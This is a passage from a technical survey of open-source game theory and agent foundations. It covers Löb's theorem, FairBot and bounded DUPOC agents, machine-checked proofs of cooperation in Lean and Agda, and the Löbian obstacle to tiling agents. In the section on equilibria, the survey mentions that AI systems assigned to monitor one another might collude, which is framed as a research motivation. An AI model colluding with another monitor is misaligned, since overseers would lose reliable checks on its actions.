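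The same commenter prefers to change how the agent chooses. For each action a, the agent finds the largest u such that PA proves A = a → U ≥ u, and it takes the action with the largest u. A spurious proof that 10 dollars yields nothing does no harm, because PA still proves A = 10 → U ≥ 10. A spurious proof could make 5 dollars look better than that only if PA proved that the agent does not take 5 dollars. But the agent would then find a higher guarantee for 5 and take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The rule therefore gives the right answer in this problem.

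Provable "if" sentences are not always a good guide to consequences. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other action pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can then prove that if the agent takes action 1, the payment is 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. It has then found a proof that action 1 pays 10, and PA also proves that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the payment is 10, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payment is 0.

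So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Since PA is consistent, most people would say that the agent would have gotten 10 if it had taken action 1.

According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, nobody should be surprised, because the logical "if" was never meant to express "what would happen if". This is a fair diagnosis, but it leaves open what should replace the logical "if" for an agent that can read its own code.

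### Objections to modal agents

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer some readers' view that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue and PrudentBot's defection is a betrayal. A person with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make the person sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by infecting their friends. If the person cared about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

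It is harder to say in what sense PrudentBot is a good agent, because no agent does best against every opponent. An opponent can be designed to reward or punish any feature of an agent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues reply that agents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no precise version of this argument.

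Opponents that are slow to start cooperating are a more natural difficulty. WaitFairBot with parameter K defects at points 0 to K of the chain, exactly as DefectBot does, and then behaves like FairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defection by some point N, so if K is large enough, the agent never achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. Whether an opponent uses PA or PA+1 can decide whether two agents cooperate, even though someone confident that both theories are sound should not care much which one the opponent uses. FairBot tolerates differences between theories better than PrudentBot does. PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, because that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □□⊥ holds.

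The results also don't carry over easily to other games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that this game has no equilibrium between modal agents, even if the players choose their agents at random. Whatever distribution one player uses, the other has a reply that wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In games with several good outcomes, agents like FairBot face a bargaining problem that Löb's theorem does not solve.

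Finally, the setting is artificial. Real agents rarely have perfect copies of each other's source code, and the proof searches may be far too long to carry out. Barasz and colleagues accept these limits and claim only to have shown that robust cooperation of this kind is possible, not that it is practical.

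## Does cooperation survive a limit on proof length?

Two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k characters still cooperate if k is large enough. Andrew Critch proved this using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and Lean has since checked a version of that theorem. A limit is a bigger problem for PrudentBot, because it needs a proof that another agent's search fails.

### Proofs with a length limit

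A real program cannot search all proofs, as the agents of Barasz and colleagues do, because the search would never end if there were no proof to find. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a bounded FairBot called DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every string of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Its counterpart, CUPOD(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

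The limit on proof length can change what an agent does. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters. CUPOD(10⁹) finds such a proof and defects.

Let S be the theory the agents use, which is PA or an extension of it, and let □ₙA mean that A has a proof in S of at most n characters. Each derivability condition now has a cost:

| Condition | Version with lengths |
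|---|---|
| **D1** | If A has a proof of n characters, then S ⊢ □ₙA |
| **D2** | S ⊢ □ₘ(A → B) → (□ₙA → □ₜB), where t is m + n plus the cost of writing the last step |
| **D3** | S ⊢ □ₙA → □ₜ□ₙA, where t = e(n) |

In D3, e(n) is the length of a proof that checks an n-character proof line by line. Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is at most a fixed multiple of n, though Critch's original theorem allows e to be any increasing computable function.

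S also needs short names for numbers. PA's usual name for k, 1 + 1 + … + 1, is longer than k characters, so an agent with budget k could not mention its own budget. Binary names solve this because their length grows only like log k.

### The bounded theorem and its proof

Critch (2016) generalized Löb's theorem to this setting. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019). With the linear bound on e, the generalized theorem is as follows.

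**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let h(k) be an increasing computable budget that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k. Suppose that, for some k₁, S proves □ₕp(k) → p(k) for all k > k₁. Then, for some k₂, S proves p(k) for all k > k₂.

The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem, but the self-referential sentence contains a second, smaller limit on proof length, m(k). Below, s stands for a constant multiple of log k, and the constant may differ between uses.

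| Line | S proves, for all large k | Reason and length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ₘψ → p) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ₛ(ψ → (□ₘψ → p)) | D1; applying line 1 to a particular k costs s |
| 3 | □ₘψ → □ₜ(□ₘψ → p) | D2, with t = m + s |
| 4 | □ₘψ → □ₜ□ₘψ | D3, with t = e(m) |
| 5 | □ₘψ → □ₜp | D2 on lines 3 and 4, with t = m + e(m) + s |
| 6 | □ₘψ → □ₕp | Line 5, **if h ≥ m + e(m) + s** |
| 7 | □ₘψ → p | Hypothesis |
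| 8 | ψ | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ₘψ | D1 on line 8, at cost s, **if m ≥ s** |
| 10 | p | Lines 7 and 9 |

Line 9 works because line 8 has a single proof that covers every large k. Applying that proof to a particular k only requires writing k down a few times.

The two conditions in bold explain the growth condition. The inner budget m must exceed s, but m appears in the proof of line 8, so we learn which multiple of log k it must exceed only after choosing it. The safest choice is therefore an m that outgrows every multiple of log k, and h must be larger still. If e is linear, m can be the geometric mean of log k and h(k).

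Critch and colleagues use a looser growth condition, requiring h(k) to exceed only *some* multiple of log k, which is too weak. Let p(k) be "k ≠ k", and choose h(k) so small that the name of k does not fit into h(k) characters. Then p(k) has no proof within the budget, S can verify this, and the hypothesis holds trivially. The theorem would then imply that S proves k ≠ k for all large k. Their results about agents are unaffected because those results use budgets of k or k/2.

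### Bounded FairBots and their relatives

Let two DUPOCs with budget k play each other, and let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of k/2 characters, adding a few characters gives a proof that a particular one of them cooperates. For large k this longer proof fits into k characters, so each agent finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. S can prove this implication, so the theorem applies with h(k) = k/2. S therefore proves p(k) for all large k, with a proof short enough for the agents to find.

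Critch and colleagues posed this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and DUPOC would defect.

DUPOC also cooperates with a broad class of other agents, roughly those that always cooperate when their opponent's cooperation is easy to verify. It defects against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse in a proof of at most k characters, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

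For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, just as their unbounded counterparts do, even though CUPOD never defects against an agent that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open their inner workings to each other should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones. This is an analogy, since institutions don't reason by formal proof. The cooperation result still holds under some uncertainty, however. If each agent looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1.

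Two further agents look for proofs of "if" sentences. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The table gives outcomes for large k, with the first agent's move first:

| Match | Outcome | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | C, C | Proved |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | D, D | Proved |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | C, C | Proved |
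| DUPOC and CIMCIC | C, C | Proved |
| DIMCID and DIMCID | D, D | Proved |
| CUPOD and DIMCID | D, D | Proved |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | D, C | Open |
| DUPOC and DIMCID | D, D | Open |
| CUPOD and CIMCIC | Anything but D, C | Still open |

### Answers since 2022

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled two of these matches for one proof system and checked the results in Lean.

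Critch and colleagues had already considered a symmetry argument for DUPOC against CUPOD. CUPOD is DUPOC with C and D exchanged, so the two should make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. But the proof checker might treat C and D differently, for instance if one has a shorter name. Duclaux and colleagues removed this possibility by adding two constants to PA for the actions, with an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof then gives another proof of the same length, so the argument works for every k. It doesn't automatically carry over to a system without this symmetry.

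DUPOC and DIMCID both defect when they play each other, provided k is large enough. DIMCID defects against every such opponent, and DUPOC defects because no proof that DIMCID cooperates exists. This result also corrected an earlier claim by Critch and colleagues, who had set DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and given mutual cooperation as the answer. DIMCID defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which is true whenever DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. A short proof that DIMCID defects therefore needs only a small extension to prove that sentence, and finding the extended proof makes DIMCID defect. It follows from the bounded Löb theorem that DIMCID does defect, which is the five-dollar mistake again.

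Critch and colleagues also asked when a population containing DUPOCs would evolve to reward easily verified cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every random starting population ended in full cooperation. This result assumes the outcomes of two undecided matches, and under the opposite assumption 95.9% of starting populations ended in full cooperation. The simulations covered only those eight programs, and the general conditions remain unknown.

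### Proving that a search fails

The undecided matches are all difficult because a true statement about what a program does may have no proof within the length limit. Imagine a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So it finds none and defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

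A proof that a search failed can thus be longer than the search's own length limit. This matters when one agent's move depends on another's failed search. For example, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, its search fails, so it cooperates. But DUPOC has to prove that the search failed, and nobody knows whether it can do so under the same limit on proof length.

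The underlying question is how long a proof S needs to show that none of its own proofs of n characters ends in a contradiction. S can prove this for each n by checking every case. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε characters for some ε > 0, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n characters are enough.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one that uses budget k for both its searches, and it defects against CooperateBot as intended. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself, or with DUPOC, depends on the open question of whether the necessary proof fits into k characters. If it does, both players cooperate, and otherwise both defect.

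The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for its second condition. A bounded one could instead use a much larger budget K for its second search. If S has no proof of a contradiction in about k characters, S can prove this by checking every string of that length. If it has one, S can prove any statement with a slightly longer proof. Either way, S proves within K characters that the copy defects against DefectBot, and S can verify this for all k at once. By the bounded Löb theorem, two copies then cooperate for large k. But K has to be exponentially larger than k, and the search takes time exponential in K.

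### What Lean has checked about proof length

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized two results about provable sentences whose proofs are very long. In both results, the size of a proof is its Gödel number, which is roughly 2ⁿ for a proof of n characters.

The first result concerns a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof with a code below f(e)", where f is a function definable in arithmetic and e is a fixed number. If a theory T extends IΣ1 and proves no false Σ1 sentences, then G is true, T proves it, and every proof of G in T has a code of at least f(e). The reasoning is the same as for the program that looks for a proof of its own defection. T can prove G because G is about only finitely many codes.

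They apply this to a function that starts with x and replaces the current value n with 2ⁿ, repeating this step x times. Its value at 3 is 2²⁵⁶, so a proof of the corresponding sentence needs roughly 256 characters. At 4, the proof needs about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ characters.

The second result is the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski speed-up theorem. Suppose T does not prove σ. Then for every computable function f, T proves some sentence π whose proofs in T all have codes greater than f(c), where c is the smallest code of a proof of π in T + σ. Adding σ as an axiom can therefore shorten, by as much as we like, proofs of sentences that T could already prove.

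The argument uses sentences of the form "σ or χ", each of which has a short proof when σ is an axiom. If T's own proofs of these sentences were never much longer, we could decide whether T proves "σ or χ" by searching up to a computable limit. We could then also decide what T + ¬σ proves, since T + ¬σ proves χ exactly when T proves "σ or χ". But T + ¬σ is consistent and contains IΣ1, so no program can decide what it proves.

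For bounded agents, a theory's strength affects which sentences a search can prove within its budget. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 may find one that an agent with the same budget misses in PA, even if PA also proves the sentence.

Saitou and Noguchi call these results a first step towards the study of feasible proofs. Neither result gives a bounded Löb theorem, which needs a version of D3 with a bound on proof length that S can verify for all k at once. Duclaux and colleagues proved such a version, building on the same Lean library. They measure proofs by symbol count instead of Gödel number, and prove the bounded Löb theorem for h(k) = k. They also replace the assumption that e is linear with a proof that it is at most a polynomial of degree 16.

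A polynomial is enough because the inner budget m can be tiny compared with k. If m is (log k)², then e(m) is about (log k)³², which is eventually smaller than k. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, this happens only once k passes 2²⁵⁶. A better argument might lower this threshold, and the Lean theorem shows only that some threshold exists.

Trying every string is impractical even at much smaller limits on proof length, since 100 printable characters give 10²⁰ strings of length 10. Critch and colleagues point out that the search order doesn't affect the theorem, so agents that try the cooperation proof first could finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a well-guided search could cooperate on an ordinary computer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept, which is fair while the required size of k is unknown.

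## Which results on cooperating agents have been machine-checked?

Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check that two DUPOCs, the bounded version of FairBot, cooperate once their limit on proof length is large enough. They also checked the outcomes of most matches among twelve programs. They define the proof system their programs use and prove the bounded Löb theorem for it, so their results need no special assumptions. An older Agda development proves Löb's theorem for small programming languages. Two other Lean papers derive cooperation from binding commitments, with agents that do not reason about each other's code.

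### From nine programs to twelve

The project first appeared in a 2026 workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*. The paper gives hand-written Lean proofs of the outcomes of matches between nine programs, which makes 45 matches if each program also plays itself. It also describes a pipeline of AI agents that turns a strategy described in ordinary language into Lean-verified theorems about how the strategy plays. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own. *Math for AI safety* credits the work to Duclaux and colleagues and treats it as the first machine-checked case of cooperation through Löb's theorem.

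The workshop paper claims to be the first Lean formalization of games between programs that search for proofs about each other. In their November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues claim to be first only for programs with limited resources. They credit Berns's Lean library, ModalAgents, with mechanizing the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. That library uses unbounded provability, so it does not model proof lengths.

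The November paper covers twelve programs and 78 matches. It proves the outcomes of 69 matches in Lean. For the other nine, it proves in Lean how the outcome depends on an open question about proof length.

### What counts as a proof

Critch and colleagues left their proof system unspecified and assumed that it was efficient enough for their arguments. Duclaux and colleagues define a specific system, S, on top of Foundation, a Lean library by Saitou and Noguchi. They prove that S has the properties they need, rather than assuming those properties and proving conditional theorems.

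A proof in S is a tree in a sequent calculus, where each node carries a finite set of formulas. Its length is the sum of two parts:

- for each node, 1 plus the number of symbols in its formulas;
- for each step that proves "there is an x such that …", the number of symbols in the term used as the example.

The second part prevents a problem with statements like "there is an x such that 0 = 0". This can be proved from 0 = 0 using any term as x, and the term appears nowhere else in the proof. If such terms did not count toward a proof's length, the statement would have infinitely many proofs of the same length, and a search through all proofs of up to k symbols would never end.

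Lean represents a program as a data structure made from ten kinds of building block. One plays a fixed move, another simulates a program and branches on the result, and a third searches for a proof and branches on whether one exists. Each program has a code number, so that sentences of S can refer to it.

These code numbers complicate the symmetry argument that settles the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD. If a statement refers to DUPOC by a plain number, swapping the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" doesn't change that number, so the new statement is still about DUPOC rather than CUPOD.

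Duclaux and colleagues solve this by putting the action constants into the programs' names. They take whichever of the two programs has the smaller code and name it with an instruction to fill in the actions of that code in the order "cooperate, defect". The other program's name is the same instruction with the order reversed, so exchanging the constants turns each name into the other. An informal proof could easily skip this step.

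### How Lean decides a match

In Lean, the definition of a match depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols *exists*, and the outcome theorems establish this by mathematical argument. Lean does not run the programs' proof searches, which would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues use three methods besides the symmetry argument.

S is sound, meaning it proves only true sentences. DefectBot never cooperates, so S cannot prove that it does, and DUPOC defects against it for every k.

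The sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k)" is true in every model of S, so by Gödel's completeness theorem S proves it, with a proof of some fixed length N. Applying the sentence to a particular k adds on the order of log k symbols. Once k exceeds the total length, DUPOC(k) finds the proof and cooperates.

**The bounded Löb theorem.** When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, the match needs the Löbian argument given earlier. The other two methods are not enough, because the sentence DUPOC tries to prove is true only if its own search succeeds.

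As with PA, D3 took the most work to prove. Duclaux and colleagues first proved the bounded Löb theorem assuming that a version of D3 with proof lengths holds for S. Proving that assumption took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

*Math for AI safety* lists the open problem of finding an explicit threshold for k above which two bounded FairBots cooperate. It proposes starting experimentally, by implementing a bounded proof search in a weak theory, running it on two specific agents, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

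### The outcomes for DUPOC

The table gives DUPOC's results against all twelve programs for large k, with DUPOC's move first.

| Opponent | How the opponent chooses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | C, C |
| DefectBot | Always defects | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the other program does against CooperateBot | C, C |
| OBot | Cooperates if the other program cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D, D |
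| DUPOC | Cooperates if it proves that the other program cooperates | C, C |
| CUPOD | Defects if it proves that the other program defects | D, C |
| CIMCIC | Cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, so does the other program" | C, C |
| DupocTrollBot | Defects if it proves that the other program is DUPOC | D, D |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does against DefectBot | D, C or C, C |
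| EBot | Defects if the other program cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if that program cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | D, C or C, C |
| CupodTrollBot | Defects if it proves that the other program is CUPOD | D, C or C, C |
| DIMDID | Defects if it proves "if I defect, so does the other program" | Anything but C, D |

The last four matches are undecided because, as described earlier, a proof that a search fails may not fit into k symbols. DBot, for example, cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against DefectBot. To prove this, DUPOC would have to show that its own search against DefectBot finds nothing. The other five undecided matches all involve CIMCIC.

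### What a reader has to trust

The Lean code contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, no `sorry`, and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, and the development took about two months.

A reader still has to judge the theorem statements and definitions. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions of their own, including those of the theory, proof length, the bounded box and the outcome of a match. These depend on definitions in Foundation. Since AI agents wrote most of the proofs, running the code through several independent kernels would also be worthwhile.

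The build process also checks that every pair of programs in the experiments either has a proved outcome or is explicitly marked as open. This guards against a table in the paper showing results that the code doesn't prove.

### Equilibria built on the outcomes

The November paper uses the known outcomes to treat the choice of program as a game. It includes eight of the programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The outcomes come from Lean, while a separate program, lrsNash, finds the equilibria using exact fractions.

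The equilibria form three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and each chooses DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. DUPOC is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. The second group has a single equilibrium, where each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both then cooperate with probability 11/18. In the third, both players always defect, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

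These figures assume that DUPOC fails to find the proofs it needs against DBot and EBot. If it finds them, the three groups remain and two more partly cooperative equilibria appear.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these equilibria because AI systems assigned to monitor one another might collude, which counts as cooperation in this model. Because such systems would rarely have each other's full source code, Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability for each possible opponent. Such a program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. The Lean formalization also includes theorems about these programs' moves.

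DUPOC is no longer protected against exploitation here, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved cooperative. In the numerical experiments, more information led to more cooperation. With α = 0.8, and information based on how programs behave, full cooperation first became an equilibrium when the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. With α = 1, full cooperation was an equilibrium only when the information was complete.

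### Löb's theorem for programs in Agda

In March 2016 Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein submitted a paper on Löb's theorem, subtitled *A functional pearl of dependently typed quining*, to a functional-programming conference. The paper uses Agda and replaces arithmetic with small programming languages, so it needs no Gödel numbers. Fallenstein also co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

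If we again read propositions as types and proofs as programs, □X is the type of source code for programs of type X. A program of type □X → X takes such code and returns a value of type X, as an interpreter would. By Löb's theorem, code for a program of type □X → X yields code for a program of type X. Let X be the empty type, which has no values. If every program in the language finishes, no program has type X, so by Löb's theorem no program has type □X → X either. A language in which every program finishes therefore cannot contain an interpreter for itself.

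Gross and colleagues represent source code as an Agda data type indexed by the type of the program it describes, which makes ill-typed code impossible to write. They have to define the language's types and code together, because the types can contain code.

The consistency proof for such a language interprets it in Agda. Each type of the language becomes an Agda type, and each piece of code becomes a value of the corresponding type. □X becomes the Agda type of code for X. If the language had code for a program of the empty type, the interpretation would produce a value of Agda's empty type. The language is therefore consistent if Agda is.

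The simplest way to include Löb's theorem is to add an operation löb, which turns code f of type □X → X into code of type X. Write ⟦f⟧ for the interpretation of f, which is a function from code for X to values of X. The new operation needs an interpretation as well, and löb(f) is itself code for X, so we can define

⟦löb(f)⟧ = ⟦f⟧(löb(f)).

Agda can verify that this definition terminates, even though it looks circular. The right side *interprets* only f, which is smaller than löb(f), and passes löb(f) along as data.

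If löb is a basic operation, the language needs no self-referential sentence. To derive löb instead, we need a type ψ equivalent to □ψ → X, as in the first line of the usual proof. We can get ψ by quining. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, and its counterpart here is a type that refers to its own code. The language can include an operation that takes a type expression φ with a slot for code and returns a type Q equivalent to φ(code of Q). If φ is "□(slot) → X", then Q is the ψ we need. The rest of the proof needs counterparts of D1, D2 and D3.

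Gross and colleagues also apply quining to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier four-line argument for two FairBots works in a language with löb. Types A and B represent the two agents' cooperation, and the type of pairs, A × B, replaces A ∧ B. The agents' definitions give a program of type □(A × B) → A × B, from which löb produces a program of type A × B. That program is a proof that both agents cooperate.

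"Provable" here means that a program of the right type exists in a language designed for the purpose. The proof is much shorter than any comparable proof for PA, but it does not imply that PA proves that the agents cooperate, and it does not cover agents with a limit on proof length.

### Cooperation through binding commitments

Two Lean papers from 2026 deal with agents that cannot read each other's code: *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* and Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*. They share a central theorem and the assumption it rests on.

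The game is a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 4 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Neither player gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. But defection is safer, since a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 2.5 points from defecting and 2 from cooperating.

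The choice of game matters when code is hidden. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, then the pure equilibria, where players don't randomize, have the same outcomes as in the original game. Only mutual defection remains in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both still possible in the Stag Hunt. Agents there need a way to settle on the better equilibrium, and Ondras provides one with a "wrapper" that all players must go through.

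Each player attests either "Cooperate" or "Defect", and the attestation is binding. One rule that works makes everyone cooperate if all attest "Cooperate", and makes everyone defect otherwise. With the payoffs above, if the other player attests "Cooperate", doing the same earns 4 points instead of 2. Otherwise, both choices earn 2. Attesting "Cooperate" is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for some player and worse for none. Lean has checked these two conclusions for two or more players, with symmetric or asymmetric payoffs.

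The rule in this example would also work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it needs only that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. The wrapper ensures that the opponent cooperates without relying on Löb's theorem, whereas DUPOC has to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

The theorem does need an honest source of attestations, which both papers express in Lean as an interface called `TrustedOracle`. To apply the theorem to a particular source, a user has to prove that its attestations match the players' intentions. The code includes one example that meets this condition and one that does not, so the condition is not trivial. Ondras only sketches how secure hardware or digital credentials might supply trustworthy attestations in practice.

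The axiom-audited version also turns `#print axioms` into an automatic test. For each of its 56 declarations, the code records which axioms Lean should report. If a later change introduces a `sorry` or a new axiom, the lists no longer match and the build fails. The test does not check whether an actual oracle is honest, because honesty is a hypothesis of the theorem and `#print axioms` does not list hypotheses.

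| Work | Agents | What "provable" means | Assumptions | Main theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues, Lean | Programs with access to each other's code, and versions with partial information | A proof in S of at most k symbols | None beyond Lean's standard axioms; nine outcomes depend on an open question | Bounded Löb theorem; 69 of 78 outcomes |
| Gross and colleagues, Agda | FairBots expressed as types | Code of the right type exists in a small language | Consistency is relative to Agda | Versions of Löb's theorem |
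| Ondras, Lean | Opaque players bound by their attestations | Not used | Truthful attestations; Stag Hunt payoffs | Attesting "Cooperate" is weakly dominant; mutual cooperation is the best equilibrium |
| *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* | As for Ondras | Not used | As for Ondras | As for Ondras, with an automatic axiom check on 56 declarations |

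## Why can an agent not prove that a successor like itself is trustworthy?

An agent that acts only on proofs would have to show that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, that theory would have to prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory can do this for every sentence. Researchers in agent foundations call this the Löbian obstacle.

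Löb's theorem helps FairBots because they make "if our cooperation is provable, then we cooperate" true by acting on the proof. An agent has no such control over the truth of most statements its successor will prove, such as "this bridge will hold."

### A parent and its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft paper. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they were looking for "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

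Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* summarizes a decision rule under which an agent using a theory T takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T of a → G. The formula a → G means "if the agent takes action a, the goal is achieved".

Suppose the parent considers building a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. If it could predict everything the successor will do, it could check each action itself, but then it would have little reason to build a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the "Vingean principle", that trust should not depend on such predictions. The parent therefore has to argue from the successor's rule. For each action a that the successor might take, it needs T to prove the following:

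| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the successor takes action a, then □(a → G) | The successor's rule |
| 2 | □(a → G) → (a → G) | **Needed, but not available in general** |
| 3 | If the successor takes action a, then G | Lines 1 and 2 |

By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if it proves a → G. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action, even a disastrous one, achieves the goal, and the rule would permit them all.

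Delegating is harder than trusting one judgement. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent that delegates has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. The agent cannot do this even for its own present reasoning.

### An example with one button

Let σ be the sentence "pressing the button is safe". The successor presses the button if PA proves σ and otherwise does nothing. The parent, which also uses PA, wants to prove "if the successor presses the button, then pressing it is safe". This is exactly □σ → σ, so there are three cases:

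- PA proves σ. The parent can approve the successor, but it could also have pressed the button itself.
- PA refutes σ. Then □σ is equivalent to □⊥, so "the successor does not press the button" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The parent can prove that the button is dangerous, but not that the successor will leave it alone.
- PA neither proves nor refutes σ. The successor will do nothing, but the parent cannot prove that it is safe.

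The successor is in fact safe in all three cases, because PA proves only true sentences.

For any particular limit k on proof length, PA does prove "if σ has a proof of at most k characters, then σ". If there is such a proof, PA proves σ, and if there isn't, PA can verify this by checking every string of that length or shorter. But each k needs its own proof. A single proof that covered every k would amount to a proof of □σ → σ, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

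### Weaker and weaker theories

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA with the extra axiom □σ → σ for every sentence σ, where □ means provability in PA. T₂ adds the same axioms about provability in T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because line 2 of the table is now an axiom of T₃.

That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses PA, and the chain ends there. Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the end. An agent whose theory contains all of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but the successor has to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves n more generations. Each generation also uses a weaker theory than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system needs.

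Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore looked for chains of agents that never end. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, they gave two constructions of an infinite sequence in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength.

One way to get such a sequence uses theories U₀, U₁, U₂, …, which refer to one another by means of the diagonal lemma. Uₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence σ, the axiom

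if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then □ₙ₊₁σ → σ,

where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Uₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, PA can verify the condition for each particular n by calculation. Uₙ therefore proves □ₙ₊₁σ → σ for every σ, and an agent that uses Uₙ can approve one that uses Uₙ₊₁.

These theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. From Uₘ onwards, the extra axioms have a false condition, so they are trivially true and the theories prove only true sentences. The extra axioms of the theory just before Uₘ are then true as well, and so on back to U₀. ZF can carry out this argument, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then every Uₙ is consistent". Now suppose some Uₙ is inconsistent. ZF proves that too, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is then inconsistent.

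Model polymorphism, which has an implementation in the proof assistant HOL4, is a later attempt to stop the strength from running out.

### The procrastination paradox

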